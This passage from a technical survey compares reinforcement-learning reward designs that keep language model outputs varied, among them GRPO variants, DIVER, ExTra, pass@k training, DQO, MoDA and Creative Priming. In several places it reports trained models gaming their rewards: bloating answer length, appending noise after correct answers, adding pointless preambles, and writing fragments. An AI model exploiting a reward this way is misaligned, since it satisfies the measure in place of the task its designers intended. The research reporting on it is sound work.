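*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) works out the consequences. Suppose a group contains two stories, each with quality $q = 0.8$, and the reward is $q(1 + 2d)$. If the stories differ ($d = 1$), each earns 2.4. If they are copies ($d = 0$), each earns 0.8. In both cases the two rewards are equal, so both advantages are zero and GRPO can't distinguish the different stories from the copies.

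Larger groups reduce the problem. For a bonus based on the average difference between pairs of answers, the share of its intended weight that survives is

$$\frac{G-2}{2(G-1)}$$

The bonus's effective weight is zero for a group of two, 1/3 of the intended weight for a group of four and 3/7 for a group of eight, and it never reaches one half. The intended weight is the one that would maximize the group's average reward. If the measure of difference is symmetric and the bonus doesn't depend on quality, a designer can compensate by multiplying the weight by 3 for groups of four or by 7/3 for groups of eight.

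No such multiplier exactly corrects a product like DARLING's, because the product scales each answer's bonus by that answer's quality. In small problems where Gao and colleagues could calculate everything exactly, the best weight they tried recovered on average 96% of the achievable objective with groups of eight and 89% with groups of four, but only 11% with groups of two.

Team-GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO, credits each answer with the change it makes to the group's average reward. In tests on a 9-billion-parameter model, the reward was quality multiplied by diversity. On *NoveltyBench*, GRPO collapsed in every run, while Team-GRPO kept the model diverse and raised utility by 1.16 with groups of two answers and 0.56 with groups of eight. DARLING also subtracted the group's mean reward, as GRPO does, with groups of eight and didn't collapse, so collapse isn't inevitable at that size.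 The two experiments used different models and somewhat different rewards.

Maximizing the average reward more faithfully helps only if that average is worth maximizing. For a problem with just one correct method, the average of the reward $q(1+2d)$, where $q$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, is highest when a quarter of the answers are wrong, because the wrong answers make the correct ones look more diverse. GRPO would still push the model toward being right every time, but an update that maximized the average reward would not. Counting only the differences between correct answers removes this incentive.

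### Bonuses for correct answers only

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a gated bonus called DIVER in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*. They used two measures of novelty that are quick to compute: how little an answer's wording overlaps with that of the other answers, and the share of its formulas that appear in no other answer. They capped the novelty score at 0.65 and gave it a starting weight of 0.1, which they reduced during training, so a correct answer could earn at most 1.065.

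With a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, DIVER with both measures averaged 43.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.7% for GRPO with the same looser clipping rule. On three science and general-knowledge benchmarks, it averaged 58.8%, compared with 55.2%. Its average pass@32 in mathematics was 70.5%, compared with 67.6%.

DIVER's advantage over GRPO persisted with many more attempts. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, pass@1024 was 86.7% for DIVER, 76.7% for GRPO and 80.0% for the untrained model. DIVER therefore solved two more problems than the untrained model, and GRPO solved one fewer. Training with DIVER took about 5% longer than with GRPO.

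To test the gate, Hu, Zhang and colleagues gave the bonus to all answers in one experiment and only to wrong answers in another. In both cases, the answers became extremely long and accuracy fell sharply. When all answers could earn the bonus, a length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy remained poor. The model had evidently been exploiting the bonus in ways unrelated to length.

This result is hard to reconcile with a theorem in the same paper, which states that adding the diversity bonus at any constant weight leaves the set of best policies unchanged. That would make the gate unnecessary for reaching a correct policy. The theorem relies on potential-based shaping, in which a model is rewarded at every step for the change in some quantity. If that quantity ends at the same value for every answer, the changes add up to the same total and can't favor one answer over another. In DIVER,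 the quantity is diversity, which ends at a different value for each answer. The paper's derivation shows that the total bonus equals the finished answer's diversity, apart from a discount factor, so a large enough bonus can make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one, as in any other sum.

DIVER's small weight also limits the bonus less than it seems to, because DIVER adds the bonus before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. When every answer in a group is correct, the rewards differ only in the bonus. If seven answers are copies and one is different, each copy gets an advantage of −0.38 and the other answer gets 2.65, whether the weight is 0.1 or 0.0001. In such groups, small differences in wording can influence the model as strongly as the difference between right and wrong does in other groups.

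It is also unclear why DIVER did better, since its answers were less varied than the GRPO model's. When Hu, Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of the finished models' answers, the GRPO model scored higher on all four measures, including two based on meaning. For wording, it scored 0.805 and DIVER scored 0.702. It is plausible that much of the GRPO model's variety was among its mistakes, but the paper doesn't report diversity among correct answers alone.

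Another experiment supports the value of varied training data. The researchers sampled twice as many answers as they needed for each problem, then trained one model on the most varied half and another on the least varied half, with correctness as the only reward. The model trained on varied answers scored 1.8 points higher in mathematics and 2.6 points higher on the other tests. Part of the reason may be that its groups of answers were less often all correct or all wrong, so more of them contributed to its training.

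A gate also can't stop a model from adding irrelevant text after a right answer if the verifier ignores that text.

### Adding the bonus after normalization

*ExTra*, whose novelty measure compares an answer with its closest match, keeps the gate but adds the bonus after normalization. The advantage of answer $i$ becomes

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)} + \gamma\, R_i\, d_i$$

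where $\gamma$ is the weight on novelty. Hu, Jia and colleagues argue that a bonus added earlier changes the mean and the standard deviation, which distorts the reward for being right.

In the eight-answer example, GRPO with division by the standard deviation gives each correct answer an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Suppose the rare correct answer earns a bonus of 1 and the five common ones, being identical, earn none. If we add the bonus before normalization, the common correct answers drop to 0.21, the rare one rises to 1.88, and the wrong ones rise to −1.46. If we add it afterward, only the rare answer changes, from 0.58 to 1.58. Adding a bonus above 2 before normalization would make the common correct answers' advantages negative, which cannot happen if we add it afterward.

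Another benefit of this order follows from Gao and colleagues' analysis. *ExTra* never subtracts a group mean from the bonus, so an answer doesn't lose credit for making the others more novel.

*ExTra* also addresses groups in which every answer is wrong, where a gated bonus does not help. It splits the failed answers into steps, picks a promising partial answer, and later asks the model to continue from there. The verifier checks the whole solution, but the model trains only on the new part.

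A model's success rate from scratch is the average of its success rates from all the partial answers it might write, weighted by how often it writes them. At least one partial answer must therefore have a success rate equal to or above that average. If the model solves a problem once in 100 attempts and finds a partial answer from which it succeeds once in 20, starting there reduces the expected number of attempts needed for a success from 100 to 20.

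Such a partial answer is hard to recognize without knowing the solution. Hu, Jia and colleagues score each partial answer by how uncertain the model was about each next token as it wrote, smooth the scores across similar partial answers, and choose the one with the lowest score. They tested the unsmoothed measure on 600 partial answers to 22 problems. Its correlation with the success rate was −0.23, the strongest of 21 measures but still weak. The measure could also favor familiar beginnings, since a model tends to be most certain when it writes something routine.

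The table gives average results for Qwen3-1.7B on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training method | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.1% | 66.4% |
| Regeneration only | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| Novelty bonus only, $\gamma = 1$ | 51.1% | 70.6% |
| Both, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 48.2% | 68.2% |
| Both, $\gamma = 1$ | 52.0% | 73.2% |
| Both, $\gamma = 5$ | 41.6% | 60.9% |

The novelty bonus accounts for most of the improvement. Regeneration alone slightly reduced pass@16, perhaps because it led the model back to familiar beginnings, but it helped when combined with the bonus. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Nemotron model, the full method raised pass@1 only from 57.9% to 58.9% and pass@16 from 77.2% to 79.8%. Hu, Jia and colleagues tested no larger models.

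The weight still matters when a gate is used. With a weight of 5, the model did worse than with plain GRPO on both measures, even though a wrong answer could never outrank a correct one in the same group. At that weight, the difference in reward between a familiar correct answer and an unusually worded one could be larger than the difference between a right answer and a wrong one, so the model would learn mostly what makes an embedding unusual.

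### How large a similarity penalty can be

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, whose diversity decay theorem describes how correctness rewards reduce variety, also calculate how much pressure for diversity a policy can bear. They use a penalty for similarity instead of a bonus for novelty. It applies only to pairs of correct answers, so a verifier gates it:

$$k_{\mathrm{eff}}(a,b) = R(a)\,R(b)\,k_{\mathrm{sem}}(a,b)$$

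Here $k_{\mathrm{sem}}$ measures how similar two answers are in meaning. If either answer is wrong, the product is zero, so a model can't reduce the penalty by making its mistakes more varied.

They add an entropy bonus, which spreads probability over all answers, right or wrong. Where training settles, the probability of a wrong answer relative to a correct one is approximately

$$\frac{p_{\text{wrong}}}{p_{\text{correct}}} = \exp\left(-\frac{1-k}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

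The number $k$ is the similarity penalty on the correct answer, and $\varepsilon$ is the weight on entropy. The reward for being correct is 1, so $1-k$ remains after the penalty.

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 and $k$ at 0.2, the ratio is $e^{-8}$, so a wrong answer is about 1/3,000 as likely as a correct one. If $k$ rises to 0.8, the ratio is $e^{-2}$, or about 1/7. At $k = 1$, the two are equally likely. Above 1, the wrong answer is more likely, because repeating a correct method lowers the reward by more than being correct raises it. At $k = 1.2$, the wrong answer is about seven times as likely.

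The ratio compares one wrong answer with one correct answer, but most problems have far more wrong answers than correct ones. With 3,000 wrong answers for every correct one, a $k$ of 0.2 would leave the model wrong about half the time. The entropy weight for text must therefore be much smaller than 0.1. The formula also leaves out the KL penalty, which would help by keeping gibberish unlikely.

A designer can't set $k$ directly, because it depends on how similar the model's correct answers are. $k$ equals a fixed setting $s$ multiplied by the average similarity between a correct answer and all the model's answers, with wrong answers counting as zero. Suppose $s$ is 1.2. If the model is always right and divides its answers equally among three unrelated methods, the average similarity is 1/3 and $k$ is 0.4, which is safe.

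If the problem has only one correct method, a model that was always right would have a $k$ of 1.2, so training couldn't settle there. With a very small entropy weight, training would settle where about one answer in six is wrong. A setting that preserves variety on one problem can therefore cause mistakes on another. To be safe on problems with a single correct method, $s$ has to stay below 1.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar tested the penalty in their twelve-answer simulation. Over a broad range of settings, wrong answers almost disappeared and all three correct strategies survived. The safety margin, $1-k$, settled at about 0.93 with the gate and about 0.48 without it, when the penalty also applied to wrong answers. In the gated runs it never fell below 0.267. Wrong answers earned 0.2 in this test instead of zero, so the actual margin was 0.2 smaller than each of these figures.

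An entropy bonus alone also preserved all three strategies, so the simulation doesn't show that the similarity penalty was necessary. The need for the penalty should be clearer in real text, where a model can earn an entropy bonus by rewording a single idea, but Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar did not train a language model with the penalty.

Nobody can list all the correct answers a language model could give, so training has to estimate the similarity from each group. In the eight-answer example, a common correct answer matches five of the eight answers, counting itself, and the rare one matches only itself. Their penalties are $5s/8$ and $s/8$. With $s = 0.8$, each common answer earns 0.5, the rare one earns 0.9 and the wrong ones earn nothing.

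## Rewarding sets of answers instead of single answers

The rewards discussed so far give each answer its own score, even when its novelty depends on the other answers in its group. Scoring several answers together is often closer to how people use a model for creative work. Someone who asks for four story ideas may need only one of them to be good.

Suppose a model can write either a safe story, which always scores 0.6 for quality, or a bold one, which scores 0.9 a third of the time and 0.2 otherwise. Bold stories average 0.43, so a reward for single stories favors the safe one. But if a reader keeps the best of four stories, the one they keep scores 0.60 on average when all four are safe and 0.76 when all four are bold. Three bold stories and one safe one do best, at 0.81, because the reader still has the safe story when all three bold ones fail.

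A policy that samples each story independently can't quite match this, because it sometimes writes four bold stories and sometimes several safe ones. Its best average is about 0.78, which it reaches when roughly one story in five is safe. The average quality of a single story then drops from 0.60 to 0.47.

### Sharing the credit for one success

Where a verifier exists, the simplest way to score a set is by whether it contains a correct answer. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) divided a model's answers to each problem into sets of $k$ and gave every answer the highest reward in its set.

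This makes credit partly a matter of luck. If one of eight answers is correct and each set has four, three wrong answers earn a reward of 1 for landing in the same set as the correct one, while the other four earn nothing. Averaging over every possible set removes the luck. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, showed that for $n$ answers, $c$ of them correct, the rewards become

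$$r_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{k}{n} & \text{if answer } i \text{ is correct} \\[2ex] \dfrac{k}{n}\left[1 - \dbinom{n-1-c}{k-1}\Big/\dbinom{n-1}{k-1}\right] & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

The term in square brackets is the chance that $k-1$ of the other answers, chosen at random, include at least one correct answer. The table shows how much higher the reward is for a correct answer than for a wrong one in a group of eight answers.

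| Correct answers in the group | $k=1$ | $k=4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.286 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.143 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.057 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.014 |
| 5 to 7 | 0.125 | 0 |

When $k$ is 4, the model learns most from problems it rarely solves. Once five of the eight answers are correct, every set of four contains at least one correct answer, so the model learns nothing more from that problem.

Pass@k training doesn't directly reward variety, since copies of a correct proof get the same reward as different correct proofs. Variety increases the expected reward only when the policy can't reliably predict which approach will work, because trying several then improves the chance that at least one succeeds.

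For graded scores, the reward becomes the expected maximum score in the set. Walder and Karkhanis illustrate this with a policy that picks numbers from a bell curve of fixed width. A number's score rises as it approaches 1 but is zero above 1. As the set size $k$ grows, the best center for the curve moves closer to 1. More of the numbers then exceed 1 and score zero, but the highest score in the set tends to be higher.

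In experiments on the MATH set of competition problems, training for pass@8 instead of pass@1 raised Gemma 2 9B's pass@16 from 42.6% to 48.4% but lowered its pass@1 from 22.2% to 20.7%. For Llama 3.1 8B, pass@16 rose from 56.8% to 61.9% and pass@1 fell from 51.2% to 48.6%. In both models, an entropy bonus lowered pass@1 by about as much but raised pass@16 much less.

In Chen, Qin and colleagues' runs, however, pass@1 rose. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) helps explain why results differ. It proves that a small enough step toward higher pass@k lowers pass@1 whenever the two objectives push the model's parameters in conflicting directions. This can happen because pass@k puts heavy weight on hard problems, and a change that improves performance on those may worsen it on easy ones. When hard and easy problems require similar skills, both measures can improve.

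One remedy is to use a large $k$ early in training and reduce it later. Walder and Karkhanis report that this improves both measures. Chen, Qin and colleagues similarly continued training after the pass@k stage, and their 7-billion-parameter model outperformed GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 on a set of puzzles.

*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) argues that Walder and Karkhanis's formulas can overstate advantages. In the version they used for their experiments, an answer's credit is how much it raises the best score in the sets that contain it, which is never negative. The 2026 paper derives an alternative whose advantages average to zero.

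### The volume of a group

A score for how much a group's answers differ can fill the gap that pass@k leaves. DQO, the method that led a model to add noise after correct answers, uses a single number for the whole group. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues turn each answer into an embedding of length 1 and collect the similarities between all pairs in a matrix $L$. The objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{G} r(x,y_i) + \alpha \log\det L\Big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

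where $\alpha$ is the weight on diversity. The determinant, $\det L$, is the squared volume of the shape that the embeddings span. For two answers with similarity $s$, it is

$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1 & s\\ s & 1\end{pmatrix} = 1 - s^2$$

For two near-copies with a similarity of 0.98, the determinant of the similarity matrix is 0.04. It rises to 0.64 at a similarity of 0.6 and to 1 for unrelated answers.

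Taking the logarithm penalizes near-copies heavily. If two answers are identical, the logarithm is minus infinity. Reducing the similarity between two answers from 0.98 to 0.6 raises it by 2.8. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues scaled their rewards so that the best answers earned about 1, and two perfect answers together would therefore earn only about 2. With $\alpha$ at 1, two different but worthless answers would outscore two excellent near-copies.

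The trained version avoids this by adding 1 to each diagonal entry of the matrix. The determinant for two answers becomes $4 - s^2$, and the same change in similarity is now worth only 0.18.

To reduce noise, training credits each answer with how much the logarithm would fall if that answer were removed. In a group of three with two copies and one unrelated answer, each copy gets log 1.5, or 0.41, and the unrelated answer gets log 2, or 0.69. The copies still get some diversity reward, and so does a wrong answer, because DQO adds the diversity score to the quality score without requiring the answer to be correct.

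A simpler measure, the average distance between pairs, can favor clusters. If two answers point in one direction and two in the opposite direction, their average cosine distance is 1.33, while four mutually unrelated answers average only 1. The adjusted determinant reverses this ranking, scoring the clustered set 5 and the unrelated set 16. Text embeddings rarely point in opposite directions, but Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues found the same tendency in a small experiment. They asked models 100 times to recommend a city to visit. After ordinary GRPO, the model kept naming the same city. Rewarding the average distance led to answers dominated by two cities, and rewarding the determinant gave the widest spread.

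Compared with training on the reward alone, DQO raised the average quality score on a set of general instructions from 5.65 to 5.92, and the best score among ten answers from 8.39 to 8.74. The share of distinct four-word sequences rose from 0.64 to 0.69. This share was 0.62 with groups of two and 0.79 with groups of eight. On GSM8K, DQO raised pass@10 from 87.9% to 91.2%, but a method that rewards entropy reached 92.6% with a slightly higher pass@1. That method did much worse on the general instructions, where its average quality score was 4.71.

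### Dividing the reward by frequency

Inverse probability scaling changes what the whole distribution of answers should look like. Instead of putting nearly all the probability on the best outcome, the policy should produce each outcome in proportion to its reward. Sinha, Elango and Liu, in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, do this by dividing an outcome's reward by its probability:

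$$\tilde r(o) = \frac{r(o)}{p(o)} \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad p^*(o) = \frac{r(o)}{\sum_{o'} r(o')}$$

A common outcome normally gets more reinforcement just because it appears more often. Dividing each outcome's reward $r$ by its probability $p$ removes this advantage, because the outcome then contributes $p \times r/p = r$ on average, whatever its probability.

In practice, the method estimates an outcome's probability by its share of the group. For example, a group of eight stories about a girl and her dog might contain six about a lost dog, which score 0.9 each, and two narrated by the old dog, which score 0.6 each. Under plain GRPO, the lost-dog stories score above the group average, so training makes them even more common. Dividing each score by the share of that kind of story gives each lost-dog story 0.9/0.75 = 1.2 and each old-dog story 0.6/0.25 = 2.4. The mean is 1.5, so training now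 favors the old-dog stories. The two rewards are equal when lost-dog stories make up 60% of the output, because 0.9/0.6 and 0.6/0.4 are both 1.5.

This resembles the uniqueness-aware method of Hu, Wang and colleagues, which divides an answer's advantage by the size of its cluster. Dividing the reward instead keeps the reward for failures at zero, so an unusual failure is penalized no more than a common one. It also provides a learning signal when every answer is correct.

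Sinha and colleagues tested the method on problems with a known, finite list of valid answers, such as finding every causal graph consistent with some data. On three tasks, GRPO found 16.0%, 31.6% and 9.5% of the valid answers, while the scaled version found 43.9%, 90.0% and 60.7%. In a drug-design task limited to 10,000 evaluations, the scaled version found 1,580 different molecules above a demanding threshold, compared with 418 for an established method.

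The 43.9% result was the best from 15 combinations of group size and a limit on how far the division can go. With groups of four, the result was 17.6%, barely better than GRPO, and there was no steady trend as groups grew larger.

In another test, a policy moved through a grid to one of two outcomes with the same reward, one reachable by 35 routes and the other by 7. GRPO with an entropy bonus almost always ended at the outcome with 35 routes. The scaled version kept reaching both, although it used only a few of the routes to each. A story idea that a model can word in many ways could gain a similar advantage over one it can word in only a few.

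Collapse is not inevitable under expected reward, although Sinha and colleagues say it is. In their own equations, the pressure toward common outcomes disappears once every outcome the policy produces earns the same reward.

Creative writing raises two more problems. If every distinct text counts as its own outcome, each story in a group of eight has a frequency of 1/8 and dividing by frequency changes nothing, so the method needs a way to group stories with the same idea. Producing outcomes in proportion to reward can also yield many mediocre ones. With one excellent idea that scores 1 and 99 dull ones that score 0.1, the excellent idea would get only 9% of the probability. Cubing the rewards first would raise that to 91%.

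### Six roles and a gate

An older way to build a varied set is to store it outside the policy. MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, divides the possible solutions into cells according to chosen features and keeps the best solution found in each. For the dog stories, the features might be the narrator and the kind of ending. The algorithm would keep a clumsy story told by the dog until it found a better one with the same narrator and kind of ending, even if it had found many excellent stories told by the girl. Quality and novelty don't need a common scale, because the algorithm compares the quality of solutions only within a cell.

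*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) builds something similar into a single policy, but without choosing the features in advance. Its method, MoDA, adds an instruction such as "You are role 3" to the prompt. There are six roles, with numbers but no descriptions, and the model writes one answer to the same request in each role. Because the instruction identifies which answer in the set the model is writing, the roles can in principle specialize, as in the example of one safe story and three bold ones. Without the instruction, the model gives a single ordinary answer.

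The reward gives each answer a quality score and adds a bonus for its distance from the closest of the other five answers. A gate blocks the bonus unless the answer's reward-model score reaches a threshold, which MoDA sets separately for each prompt from five answers by the original model:

$$\tau = s_{\min} + \alpha\,(s_{\max} - \bar s)$$

If the five answers score 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the threshold is 4 + 0.5 × (8 − 6) = 5. The threshold is thus lower for hard prompts than for easy ones. The quality score levels off above the threshold and has a weight of 1, while the bonus has a weight of 100, so the gate is the main protection for quality. Separate penalties discourage long answers, language switching, odd formatting and mentions of the role number.

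The title comes from a test in which the trained model named 40 different shades of blue in 100 answers, compared with 18 for the original Qwen3-8B. When asked for a well-received book, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The six roles named six different books, though four had the word "night" in the title.

On a held-out set of open-ended requests, the average embedding distance between answers rose from 0.132 to 0.482. Average accuracy on seven general benchmarks also rose, from 62.9% to 73.2%. Much of the accuracy gain came from two multiple-choice tests on which every other trained model also improved, so it may partly reflect better use of the answer format.

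The accuracy figure comes from the model without roles, so it is weak evidence of the quality of the varied answers. The quality score on *NoveltyBench*, a more direct test, rose from 4.58 to 5.47 when the model answered without first reasoning at length. With reasoning on, the average distance rose from 0.258 to 0.800, but quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39. On a test of proposing research papers, the method barely increased diversity and slightly lowered quality.

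Shorter training runs separated the effects of the gate and the roles. Replacing the gated bonus with a weighted sum worked tolerably well at a weight of 1, but at a weight of 10 the model's accuracy with roles fell to 5.7%. With the gate, it was 71.6% even at a weight of 100. The roles mattered less. The average distance was 0.239 when training used the same role for every answer and 0.257 when it used six roles, so most of the added variety came from the gated reward.

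The researchers had to adjust the penalties for each model. GLM-4-9B mixed languages so badly that they raised the penalty for doing so at least a hundredfold. It also learned to open with pointless preambles, which its reward model didn't penalize. Removing the preambles afterward raised its *NoveltyBench* quality score from 2.74 to 3.30, still below the original model's 4.14.

### Training the advice instead of the answers

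All these methods still reinforce particular answers, so they face the creative paradox, in which rewarding a novel answer makes it less novel. To avoid this, Albalak and colleagues developed Creative Priming, which instead reinforces advice about how to approach a request.

It uses two copies of Qwen3-8B, a priming model and a writer. The priming model reads the request and writes a primer, a few sentences of advice for that request. The writer, which stays frozen, reads both and produces the answer. During training, the priming model writes eight primers per request, and the writer produces eight answers for each primer. GRPO then makes the better primers more likely.

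A primer's reward is the product of six factors, each between 0 and 1. Three concern the answers to that primer: their average creativity (quality times deviation), how much they differ from one another, and how much they differ from the answers to the other primers. The other three concern the primer itself: a judge's rating, its distance from the other primers for the same request, and its distance from primers for other requests.

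One test request was to describe the first thing a time traveler notices. The original model described a swirling, iridescent sky. A primer suggested focusing on an object that shouldn't exist in that era, and the writer described an obsidian tablet with faintly pulsing strands of metal in its cracks.

Process and product are less cleanly separated than the theory suggests. The same primer included "a hand-carved wooden tablet glowing with blue light" as an example, so the answer's main image came largely from the primer. Another primer contained a sample joke about trying to build a time machine, and the writer's joke followed its sentence pattern. The paradox can also return with the primers themselves, because rewarding a successful primer makes it recur. The two factors for distance between primers are meant to counter this.

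The main comparison used 100 requests from *NoveltyBench*, with 64 answers to each. The baselines, DARLING and DGRPO, both multiply quality by diversity, but DGRPO measures diversity as an answer's average embedding distance from the rest of its group. In the table, the rewards for the two baselines and Creative Priming also included a deviation term. Quality and deviation are scored out of 100, and the last column gives the number of answers that were novel, good and distinct from one another.

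| Method | Quality | Deviation | Distinct answers | Novel, good and distinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained primers | 91.7 | 13.1 | 20.0 | 4.5 |
| DGRPO | 77.3 | 25.6 | 33.4 | 7.6 |
| DARLING | 88.4 | 24.7 | 28.1 | 16.4 |
| Creative Priming | 85.7 | 25.0 | 45.3 | 22.8 |

Without the deviation term, Creative Priming still produced 16.1 such answers, compared with 6.0 for DGRPO and 1.8 for DARLING.

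### Larger groups and shorter answers

Albalak and colleagues also trained DGRPO with larger groups to see whether more samples would close the gap. As group size increased from 8 to 64, deviation rose steadily from 25.6 to 33.5, but quality ended at 69.1, down from 77.3. The number of novel, good and distinct answers rose from 7.6 to 15.3 with groups of 32, then fell to 9.7 with groups of 64. They take this as evidence for the paradox, since reinforcing more successes eventually made the system less creative.

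Other explanations fit at least as well. The reported margins of error cover only differences among requests, so one unusually bad training run could account for the fall at 64. The test also used requests the model never trained on. Repeating a rewarded story can't directly lower scores on those requests, so the lower scores must come from broader changes in how the model writes.

The most obvious feature of DGRPO's answers was their length, which averaged 23 tokens, compared with 261 for the original model. When asked for the coolest unsolved problem, the DGRPO model once answered "primes + even numbers = infinity", which the judge scored 11 out of 100.

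The reward did little to discourage this because DGRPO passed the reward model's quality score $q$ through a curve that levels off, $1/(1+e^{-(q+5)})$. An answer with a score of 0 gets 0.993 and one with a score of 5 gets 0.99995, so a large improvement in quality hardly changes the reward. Albalak and colleagues tried raising the quality term to higher powers, up to its square, and quality stayed between 76.5 and 80.1. Squaring a number close to 1 hardly changes it, so this test is weak evidence for their conclusion that reweighting can't fix the trade-off. Creative Priming used the same curve with less harm, probably because its frozen writer could not learn to write fragments.

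### How far to trust the 22.8

Albalak and colleagues chose both the compound measure and its thresholds. An answer counted as good if it scored at least the average of the original model's answers to the same request. It counted as novel if its embedding was at least 0.2 away from the closest of 64 original answers. When they combined the results over all possible thresholds, Creative Priming scored 1,003, DGRPO 658 and DARLING 639. Creative Priming's lead therefore doesn't depend on the chosen thresholds, but DARLING's large lead over DGRPO does.

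The quality scores came from a judge model, Qwen3-235B, and were not checked against human ratings. The judge belongs to the same model family as the model that wrote the answers and may favor that family's style, which Creative Priming changed least. By a measure based on common words such as "the" and "of", Creative Priming's answers drifted about half as far from the original style as DGRPO's and a third as far as DARLING's.

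Novelty here is also relative to Qwen3-8B, so an answer can count as novel even if people already know it well. When asked to name a UFC fighter, the original model chose Conor McGregor and the primed model chose Royce Gracie, who is famous for his part in the sport's early history.

Creative Priming also benefited from using a different primer for each of its 64 answers, while the baselines answered the same prompt 64 times. Varying the prompt raised diversity from 12.3 to 20.6 even with untrained primers, but only 4.5 of the answers passed both filters, so training the priming model accounts for most of the final result.

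The trained primers also worked with models that were not used in training. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the writer, the number of distinct answers out of 64 rose from 2.8 to 28.5, and quality rose from 90.2 to 94.3. Prompting alone can produce much of that variety. Verbalized sampling, which asks a model to list several answers with their probabilities, produced 23.9 distinct answers from the same model, but only 10.1 passed both filters, compared with 16.8 for Creative Priming and 32.3 for the two methods together.

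### Why DARLING did worse than in its own paper

Without a deviation term, DARLING produced 1.8 answers that were novel, good and distinct. This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who found that DARLING preserved variety and raised quality. Part of the difference is due to what each study compared DARLING with. In Li and colleagues' experiments, it produced far more distinct answers than plain GRPO but only slightly more than the untrained 8B Llama model. Albalak and colleagues didn't include plain GRPO, and they also found a small gain over the untrained model, Qwen3-8B, from 18.1 to 20.5 distinct answers out of 64.

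The choice of measure also affects the results. The filters require deviation from the original model, but DARLING's own reward does not include it. Adding a deviation term to the reward raised DARLING's count from 1.8 to 16.4.

Training length doesn't explain the gap. Albalak and colleagues trained DARLING for ten passes through the data, following its original recipe, and the other methods for two. For DARLING without the deviation term, distinct answers peaked at 26.5 after four passes and then declined. With the term, only 1.2 answers passed the filters after two passes, so stopping there would have made the comparison far worse for DARLING.

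The way Albalak and colleagues calculated advantages may have hurt DARLING's results. Li and colleagues got much less variety from DARLING when they divided by the standard deviation. Albalak and colleagues' GRPO formula includes that division, and they write that their models differ only in the reward, but they also say they used DARLING's original settings. They also multiplied diversity by the raw reward-model score, so greater diversity would have lowered the reward for any answer with a negative score.

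*Forty Shades of Blue* also trained Qwen3-8B with DARLING, using the original recipe, and the average distance between answers on *NoveltyBench* rose from 0.224 to 0.335. In Albalak and colleagues' experiment, which started from the same model, a similar measure on the same benchmark fell slightly, from 12.3 to 11.7 on a scale of 100. The two experiments used different embeddings, and *Forty Shades of Blue* turned the model's reasoning off, while Albalak and colleagues left it on. Since DARLING raised diversity in one experiment and lowered it in the other, some of the difference between 16.4 and 22.8 may come from the training setup instead of the training advice.

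## Rewards for conjectures and research ideas

In the experiments described so far, the request came from a person or a benchmark, so the reward only had to score the answer. A model that proposes a theorem or a research project also chooses the question, so its reward has to account for whether the question was worth asking.

### True, new and worthless

A proof checker such as Lean can confirm almost instantly that

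$$7{,}304{,}918{,}265{,}537 + 2{,}481{,}650{,}937{,}128 = 9{,}786{,}569{,}202{,}665$$

There are about $8 \times 10^{25}$ ways to choose two 13-digit numbers, so almost certainly nobody had ever written this sum down. It is correct, but no mathematician has any use for it. A reward function that gives a novelty bonus only to valid proofs would still give this sum the full bonus if it measured novelty against the published record.

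Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, recalls the "British Museum algorithm", an early baseline in automated reasoning that derived one true statement after another from a set of axioms. It yielded almost nothing that anyone would call mathematics. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) applies the same point to reward design. Rewarding an agent for every new state helps it learn a maze but fails in mathematics, where only some new states are interesting.

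Novelty can also be absent from valuable work. Gangloff's example is a reformulation that adds no new fact but shortens many existing proofs.

When people choose the problem, they have already decided that an answer is worth having. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) uses reinforcement learning on open problems where a concrete object, such as a step function, proves a bound. The reward depends only on how good the bound is, and it is zero if the object fails a validity check. This single number can cover both correctness and novelty, because a valid bound that beats the published record must be new.

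### Hard but provable

Systems that invent their own theorems have no existing record to beat, so they require difficulty as well as novelty and correctness. In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, Gabriel Poesia and colleagues (2024) trained an agent that makes conjectures and tries to prove them. The reward favors conjectures that the agent finds hard but can still prove. Starting from a randomly initialized network and the axioms of propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory, the agent became better at generating true and challenging conjectures.

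A reward for difficulty fades much as a reward for novelty does. As the agent gets better at proving theorems, a conjecture that used to be hard becomes easy and stops earning a reward, which pushes the agent toward new ones.

Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, applied a similar rule to a language model that already knew some formal mathematics. Their conjecturer reads a known theorem, its proof and one lemma from that proof, then proposes a related statement. A prover makes 32 attempts at it. If $\hat P(c)$ is the share of attempts that succeed on conjecture $c$, the conjecturer learns from $c$ only if

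$$0 < \hat P(c) \le \tfrac{1}{4}$$

and the proof uses the lemma. The prover must therefore succeed between one and eight times. This excludes the sum of two 13-digit numbers, which a competent prover would get right every time.

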